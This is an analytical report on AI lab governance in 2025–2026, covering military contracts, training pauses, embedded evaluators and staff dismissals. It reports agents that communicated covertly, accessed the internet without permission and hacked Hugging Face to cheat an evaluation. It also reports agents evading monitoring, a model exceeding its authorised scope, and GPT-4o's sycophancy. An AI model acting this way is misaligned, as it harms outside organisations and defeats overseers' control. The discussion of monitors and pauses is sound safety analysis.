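OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's limits look at least as strict as those Anthropic had asked for, and there is one more of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July, in which the company said its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions".

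The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had punished Anthropic for wanting, probably because OpenAI's were worded differently. The contract language that OpenAI released in February let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, this limit could shrink too, whereas Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same. After criticism, OpenAI added wording within days to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans.

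OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. A filter that OpenAI runs itself might stop a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic's bans depended on the Pentagon obeying a clause, and Anthropic couldn't check whether it did.

Less is known about Google's terms. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported contract, the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Google can't veto lawful operations. The year before, Google had withdrawn its pledge not to build AI for weapons, so it had no written rule of its own to set aside when it agreed.

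In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, their competitor, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Another 38 people from AI companies told Lin's court that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Hundreds of Google employees reportedly asked their chief executive to turn down classified military work. Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have given up a contract in response, though criticism seems to have improved OpenAI's wording.

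### Why the labs chose differently

Dependence on government business doesn't explain much. Military sales were a small part of what any of these companies earned or hoped to earn. Google, which sells cloud services as well as AI to the Pentagon, perhaps had the most other business to protect. But Anthropic refused even though it was vulnerable too, through its suppliers and customers.

Michael accused Anthropic in his memo of using the negotiations for public relations. A public stand against surveillance appeals to some customers and recruits, and Anthropic's leaders must have known this. However, Amodei's emails show him defending the limits in private from December, before the press covered the dispute, and offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have ended the relationship quietly. Reputation may have made refusing easier, but it probably wasn't the main reason.

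OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they oppose roughly the same uses. OpenAI and Google could sign because they accepted contract limits that largely follow the law or that the company can't enforce against a lawful order. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. Conviction is the best explanation for why Anthropic wouldn't accept the same compromise. It told the court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

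No board, trust or safety committee at any of the three labs is publicly known to have made the decision. In its account of the facts, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Amodei negotiating, attending the meeting with Anthropic's head of policy, and issuing the refusal, but doesn't mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They may have approved the refusal privately, and being a public benefit corporation probably made refusing easier for Anthropic, but neither would mean that a formal body insisted on it.

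The usage policy was also a written rule, so Anthropic's formal structure and its leaders' convictions both favoured refusing, and the outcome can't fully separate their effects. The company's treatment of its other rules is more revealing, because it was evidently willing to rewrite them. It gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use during the talks, and on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum it replaced the safety policy that contained its pledge to pause. The two bans seem to have survived because Amodei wasn't willing to change them, which supports the view that leaders decide and also means that a different chief executive could have signed.

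### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argues that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. If every supplier could choose which lawful missions to support, the country's defence would depend on the consciences of a few company founders. AI adds to the worry because a company can train its preferences into a model in ways that a buyer may not detect.

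As a practical example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it comes close to giving a company a say in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, but replies that refusing to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. The Pentagon could end the contract and buy from someone else, as Lin also said, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. On this view, a supplier that says its product is too unreliable to choose whom to kill is warning the customer about a product the supplier knows better. On surveillance, Anthropic replies that "lawful" is too low a standard when the law has not caught up with the technology. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security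 officials have asked the appeals court to rehear the case (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*), arguing in part that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

As long as the Pentagon has other good suppliers, it loses some quality or convenience when a lab refuses, and comparing the refusal to a veto is an exaggeration. If only one lab had a capability the military needed, or if every leading lab refused together, a refusal would determine what the military could do, and Hegseth's argument would be much stronger. Congress could settle part of the question by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

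None of this justifies the blacklisting. Even if elected officials should have the final say over military uses, they can have it by choosing another supplier, without trying to stop the lab's other customers from dealing with the lab.

### When labs help to write the rules

Labs also press governments. In autumn 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI bill that critics said would make it very hard to stop a lab. Anthropic defended the draft and revised it.

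Anthropic has an understandable interest in how high the legal bar for government intervention is after February, when the government punished it before assembling its reasons. A high bar would protect careful labs, but it would protect reckless ones just as well. If officials suspect that a model in training could escape its developer's control but must first prove in court that a catastrophe is likely, the training may finish before the hearing does. If they can instead halt the training for 30 days and justify the order afterwards, a lab that did nothing wrong may fall a month behind its rivals. Any such bill should let officials act quickly on evidence of danger while preventing them from acting on a grudge. A lab that wants governments to restrain the whole industry, as Amodei says he does, has to accept some risk of being wrongly restrained itself.

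On 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld the ban, Anthropic signed an accord with the administration that had blacklisted it. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed too. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The three promises closely match what people who favour formal structure recommend. They would change Meta and xAI the most, although Zuckerberg and Musk could replace the members of any committee that displeased them. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so the main addition there is the auditor. The auditor's value will depend on who chooses it, what it can see and whether it publishes what it finds.

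The administration threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation and to cut the company off from its business partners unless it removed two limits on the military's use of Claude. By contrast, it asked for an unenforceable promise when it sought safeguards from six of the most powerful companies in AI.

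## Why labs paused training and held back models in 2026

The White House accord left each lab to decide when to slow down. Several did so in 2026, mostly after their own AI agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission. In 2025, OpenAI had gone ahead despite doubts among its staff, though the failure that followed was much milder.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update got through the company's review.

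Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model by hand, checked it for safety problems and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the new version. Some of the expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but their main worry was its tone, and nobody had named sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

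The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Because the testers had no rule to appeal to, the decision depended on which evidence OpenAI trusted more, and it chose the numbers over the testers' judgment.

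The numbers were a poor check on this fault, although it isn't absurd to trust them over a few testers' vague feeling, which will often be wrong. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so asking more users whether they liked it was unlikely to show that it had become too agreeable.

OpenAI responded by making the testers' judgement a formal reason to stop a launch. It promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user data looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. These changes all applied to launches, but the worst failure of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI never meant to launch.

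### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal software service. They were supposed to work separately, and many weren't supposed to have internet access. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used similar methods to work together, and between the 11th and 13th they broke into Hugging Face. They were mostly looking for a way to cheat on the evaluation.

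OpenAI published its account on 26 August, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the board |
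| 27 June | An alert led responders to a message board that agents in the evaluation were using | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Another alert showed that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI took it offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
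| 19–20 July | A further alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Even then, shutting down the models took time. According to its technical report, OpenAI had reported all work with that family of models shut down by 23 July, but found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

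Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings, but staff also failed to pass them on. On 5 July, the people deciding how to respond thought they had a compromised server, but colleagues had already seen agents using it to communicate. That was a good reason not to restart the evaluation two days later.

OpenAI's record goes beyond the single decision of 27 June, but it looks more like the scattered information that Vaughan also blamed than like normalised deviance. Staff found agents doing something forbidden at least three times, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. But different people seem to have made each decision without knowing about the others, whereas NASA's engineers knew what they had accepted before.

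### The missing monitors

OpenAI had an automated system that read the reasoning its models write as they work and flagged signs of misbehaviour. It ran on many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring using hindsight from the incident.

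OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. This is a good reason to remove filters that block hacking, but a weaker reason to leave out a monitor that doesn't block anything.

The company now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

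One of the new rules addresses what went wrong on 27 June. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff had to decide whether there was enough reason to stop. Making a pause the default should make it easier for a junior employee to interrupt expensive work at night. It will also cause some unnecessary stoppages, and the rule will probably last only if managers don't blame people for them.

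### What the outside investigators could examine

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

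The three investigators examined what the agents did, within limits set by OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. He wrote that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope. The version Redwood Research published gives a longer range, starting on 26 June. Either way, the investigation left out the warning in late May and the week before OpenAI detected the attack.

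The account of what staff knew, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company was candid about several embarrassing facts, but it hasn't explained why the May warning went no further or why it restarted the evaluations so soon. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The board also examines staffing, training and management, and most of the unanswered questions about this incident concern those subjects.

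### The pauses and delays

The labs slowed down in at least seven ways after the July attack.

| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | Written rule invoked | Did the public already know of the trigger? | Length and cost | Has it ended? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and the abilities of its next model, Astra | OpenAI's management | Partly its Preparedness Framework | Yes | Two weeks; "significant cost", no figure | Yes |
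| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The same | OpenAI's management | Partly the same | Yes | Weeks; delayed research | Yes, on 28 August |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet in September | OpenAI's management | None in public | Apparently not | 11 days; no figure | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI's management | None in public | No | Open-ended; lost or delayed sales | No sign that it has |
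| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Its own agents had broken into three organisations | Anthropic's management | None in public | Yes | Several weeks; no figure | Apparently for the environments; unclear for the evaluations |
| Anthropic's first stage of training for a recent model | A need for better security | Anthropic's management | None in public | No | No figures | Unclear |
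| Meta's launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Meta's management | None in public | No | No figures | Unclear |

The dates for August come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Reuters covered the cancelled October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic described its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta's delay is known mainly from Mark Zuckerberg. ETV Bharat reported that he mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down.

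In most cases, "management" in the table is inferred. No board, trust or safety committee has publicly said it made any of these decisions, although one could have been involved.

Every pause of known length was short. Nobody has published what the pauses cost. A lab can recover part of the loss by giving idle processors and researchers other work; OpenAI, for example, moved staff to security and safety.

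OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. It restarted training three weeks before announcing this on 23 October, so nobody outside could have objected beforehand. METR and Redwood had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

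### What made them slow down

A written threshold partly explains why OpenAI stopped some training in August. Earlier that month it had said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach Critical, the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework, for hacking. At that level the framework calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. But OpenAI described its new safeguards as a response to the Hugging Face attack and, separately, to Astra's abilities, so it would probably have stopped some training without the threshold. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The threshold seems to have led to better precautions and a short delay.

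The September pause is harder to explain by a threshold, because OpenAI isn't known to have invoked one. It stopped work on all its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began around 20 September, the day of the incident. In the spring and summer, OpenAI had taken eight weeks between a first sighting and a shutdown.

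This could equally be evidence for formal structure or for culture. OpenAI had promised in August to introduce new monitoring and new rules on stopping work. But after July, everyone at the company also knew what a small escape might turn into, and managers might have stopped the work without any new rule. The rules and the culture changed at the same time and for the same reason. A better test would be a similar incident a few years from now, when the rules are still in force but many of the staff don't remember July.

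Publicity mattered in some cases. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's measures both came after the attacks became public. Each company also had an ordinary legal reason to stop, because its software had broken into other people's computers and might do so again. Publicity explains the September pause less well, since that pause seems to have started several days before OpenAI announced it. Still, OpenAI had good reason to expect that any new escape would become public. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and researchers outside the company had also linked its agents to an attack in May, according to the Hindustan Times.

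Fear of the federal government seems to have been a weaker motive. President Trump said people calling for guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen" and dismissed proposals to slow down as a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. A lab that wanted to please the White House had little reason to pause. State governments demanded more, but their bills mostly concerned transparency and audits.

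Staff had more leverage than usual. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that top researchers are so scarce that they can challenge executives openly. An OpenAI investor cited in the article thought chief executives had to put safety first to keep these researchers. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition for pacing frontier AI development. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and employees said they had helped persuade OpenAI to support regulation.

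These examples are about lobbying, though, not stopping work. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology. The August pause also came before the September staff protests, so they can't have caused it. Staff pressure may have made later pauses easier to order, because executives knew many of their best researchers would approve.

Of these decisions, OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra most resembles resisting commercial pressure. OpenAI had planned a public launch but got the test result beforehand, and no attack by the model had forced it to act. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so OpenAI may have been holding back a product that didn't work properly. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The case that OpenAI resisted commercial pressure will be much stronger if GPT-6.1 remains unreleased into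 spring 2027 while rivals sell something comparable, although OpenAI could replace it with a newer model.

Anthropic acted for similar practical reasons. According to the Hindustan Times, its researchers at first took the Hugging Face attack as proof that their approach was safer. Then the company found attacks by its own agents. The written promises to delay in its Responsible Scaling Policy don't cover a badly configured test, so its managers must have relied on their judgement.

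Most of these slowdowns began after something had gone wrong, and those that ended did so once the lab thought it had fixed the problem. This is close to the trial and error that David Robinson criticised in his essay on leaving OpenAI. Pausing after a failure is better than carrying on, but it gives little reason to expect a lab to stop before its first serious accident of a new kind.

### Amodei's call to slow down

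Dario Amodei published a more ambitious proposal on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Under his three-step plan, labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally.

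The essay appeared at the end of a week in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of self-improving AI and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research. The timing suggests that staff influenced Amodei, though he had raised similar worries before. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed within a day that development needed to slow. Some sceptics saw a financial motive, since OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling with the cost of computing power and might have wanted more time before selling shares.

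Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This was the easiest step to carry out because a lab can do it without falling behind its rivals.

### What the embedded evaluators can do

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's, including desks, company laptops and internal tools. The team normally can't see some material, including customers' data, privileged legal advice and the design of the models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The team can publish its conclusions on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly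 if it thinks the redactions go too far.

These terms are much better than the ones OpenAI set in July, because the evaluators can look at how the company behaves in ordinary weeks, not only during a period the company chose after an accident.

So far only METR has this employee-level access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has also created two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, but no embedded team there had been publicly confirmed by late November.

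Anthropic compares its evaluators from METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners work in larger teams with decades of practice, and he expects METR's staff to spend much of their time just keeping up with documents. METR also has less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can give orders. It is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish what it finds.

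Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the best case for placing outside evaluators inside labs. Apollo, which hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which came from a research model still in development. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May might have heard about the message board and asked why the evaluations were continuing, though it's unclear whether anyone would have listened. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in a lab's decisions.

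### The rift in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report a deep disagreement inside the two companies. Both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. According to the sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, because they have become very hard to control in internal tests. Some researchers think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models altogether.

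Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to training it had delayed to improve security. After the company's stock market debut, Amodei had also promised not to yield to pressure from business or politicians.

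The sources were anonymous, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. Two dozen people is also a small share of two companies with thousands of employees. But the story is consistent with what some senior people say under their own names. Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published an essay calling for industry-wide limits on AI development. He argued that progress beyond those limits should depend on how well labs understand their models. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

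Executives and some of their researchers may agree about the danger more than the word "rift" suggests, but they differ over what a lab should do if its rivals don't stop. Executives tend to want limits that apply to everyone, while these researchers want their own company to stop first. Anthropic faced the same choice over its pledge to pause.

One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the labs and sell only narrower products built with them. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this. A lab would also give up less than it appears to, because it could still use the model to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. Most of the labs' formal checks apply to releases. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, can halt a launch but may never review a model that isn't sold.

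## Whether staff can object and be heard

When a lab keeps a dangerous model to itself, its staff may be the only people who know how the model behaves, because they run the tests and read the logs, often months before a board or an outside evaluator sees a report. They are also hard to replace. Curi reported that competition for the most sought-after researchers had driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that labs let these researchers post their opinions on X fairly freely.

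### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses when an organisation people belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but once she has left, she can no longer argue for change from inside.

At an AI lab, the financial risk of resigning or objecting depends partly on shares. Suppose a lab grants a researcher $4 million in shares that become hers to keep in equal parts over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million, unless a rival compensates her. If she stays and objects, she loses the $3 million only if the lab fires her. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that, objecting costs her $300,000 on average, plus any harm to her promotion prospects. If the lab then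 fires a colleague who had objected, she might raise her estimate to 50%, which would raise the average cost to $1.5 million.

She would normally expect to keep the $1 million that has already vested, whatever she does. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put that money at risk too.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. He refused, which put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox reported the terms that May, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But the threat could have silenced people even if OpenAI never carried it out, and nobody knows how many former employees kept quiet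 because of it.

In June 2024, eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked labs to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

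A lab would find the last request hard to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories gave few details of what they had seen. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, though people who say that a contract keeps them quiet can't easily give details. About half the signatories were anonymous, including all the current OpenAI employees.

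Leopold Aschenbrenner, a superalignment researcher whom OpenAI had fired in April, gave his account the same month. OpenAI accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. In *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, Silicon UK could not establish what the information was. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023 and had written a memo criticising the company's security. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarised these claims and stressed that they were only one side of the story. OpenAI later said that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised didn't lead to his dismissal.

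### Resignations and a petition in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with it and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like this is retaliation. The company would also find it hard to disprove it.

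Two researchers resigned the next month. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought would give the company a reason to exploit what users had confided. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News. Outsiders could follow the decision Hitzig objected to, but Sharma's letter was too general for them to check. There is no public sign that either company changed course as a result.

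Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had more effect. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", The Standard reported. Colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, so his exit gave staff still inside more influence. Staff elsewhere were equally open. Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, posted under his own name that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Two years earlier, no current OpenAI employee had been willing to put their name to a much milder letter.

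More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. It appears to be the same letter that Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* dates to that summer. In that letter, staff at major developers called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing after Coxon resigned, but this commits their companies to little until rivals agree to slow down too.

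### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three wanted OpenAI to keep the ability to monitor its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning models write out as they work. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, urging developers to preserve this ability. They worried that newer designs might let models reason for longer while writing down less.

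In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that labs avoid such designs. Balesni shared it inside OpenAI and helped write a similar one. He says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact. The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

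On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The team found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

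They say they received different reasons and no written explanation.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | He had dealt with an outside party, METR, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised the contact, and he had removed sensitive details |
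| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't act when she asked it to end; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They denied leaking anything and urged the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to work with outside experts. In a passage quoted by Financial Express, they also warned that "fear and unclear rules" would hold back safety work.

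OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its inquiry had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It also said that the decision was not about raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for raising them.

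Later reporting added details but didn't settle the dispute. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of the leak. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes OpenAI on a "pattern of misconduct", which the company has not described.

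The public still doesn't know who the source was or what information the three allegedly mishandled. It would be especially useful to know whether OpenAI kept other employees who used Signal in the same way but hadn't challenged the company. If it did, retaliation would be a more likely explanation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public.

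OpenAI had let all three researchers post about the dangers of AI for weeks, which counts against the simplest charge of retaliation. Korbak had even written that he was glad he could say how unhappy he was with the company. But managers may have tolerated the posts and still resented the researchers' internal campaign. Warning that AI could end the world doesn't reveal trade secrets, while the campaign concerned the design of OpenAI's best models and how much outsiders could see. Balesni said part of him hoped for a more innocent explanation, that paranoid people who hadn't slept enough had run the investigation badly. The public evidence fits that explanation about as well as it fits either side's main account.

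### Secrecy and the people who stayed

OpenAI had good reasons to protect its designs. A rival that obtained them could catch up without doing the research, and a leak to a careless rival could make everyone less safe. Spying was also a realistic worry. Free Press Journal reported that the authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic also withholds its models' designs from METR's evaluators.

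A lab can reasonably dismiss someone who gives away a design, but the effect on other employees depends on what they think happened. Employees who know exactly which rule a colleague broke can avoid breaking it, while those who know no more than the public does may conclude that it is safest not to talk to outside experts or voice criticism.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and he probably hears mostly from people who sympathise with him. Still, his claim is plausible, and such fear would make outside evaluators less useful even if they worked on site.

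OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports but gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can tell the public through an evaluator.

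Korbak wants labs to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. The researchers' letter describes OpenAI developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, when nobody had dealt with a similar incident before. A short list of approved channels and forbidden subjects would probably have protected OpenAI's secrets and let Korbak know whether he was breaking a rule.

### When staff pressure has changed a decision

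Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that pressure on AI companies from journalists, outside advocates, and staff who object or resign has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. He thinks it works because many employees want to do the right thing, and because companies fear they will struggle to hire and keep talent if their staff come to see them as "the bad guys". He also thinks events are moving too fast to wait for legislation.

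| Year | What current or former staff objected to | Did the decision change? | Other pressure on the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Google's drone-footage contract with the Pentagon | Yes, but Google withdrew the resulting pledge in 2025 | Public criticism |
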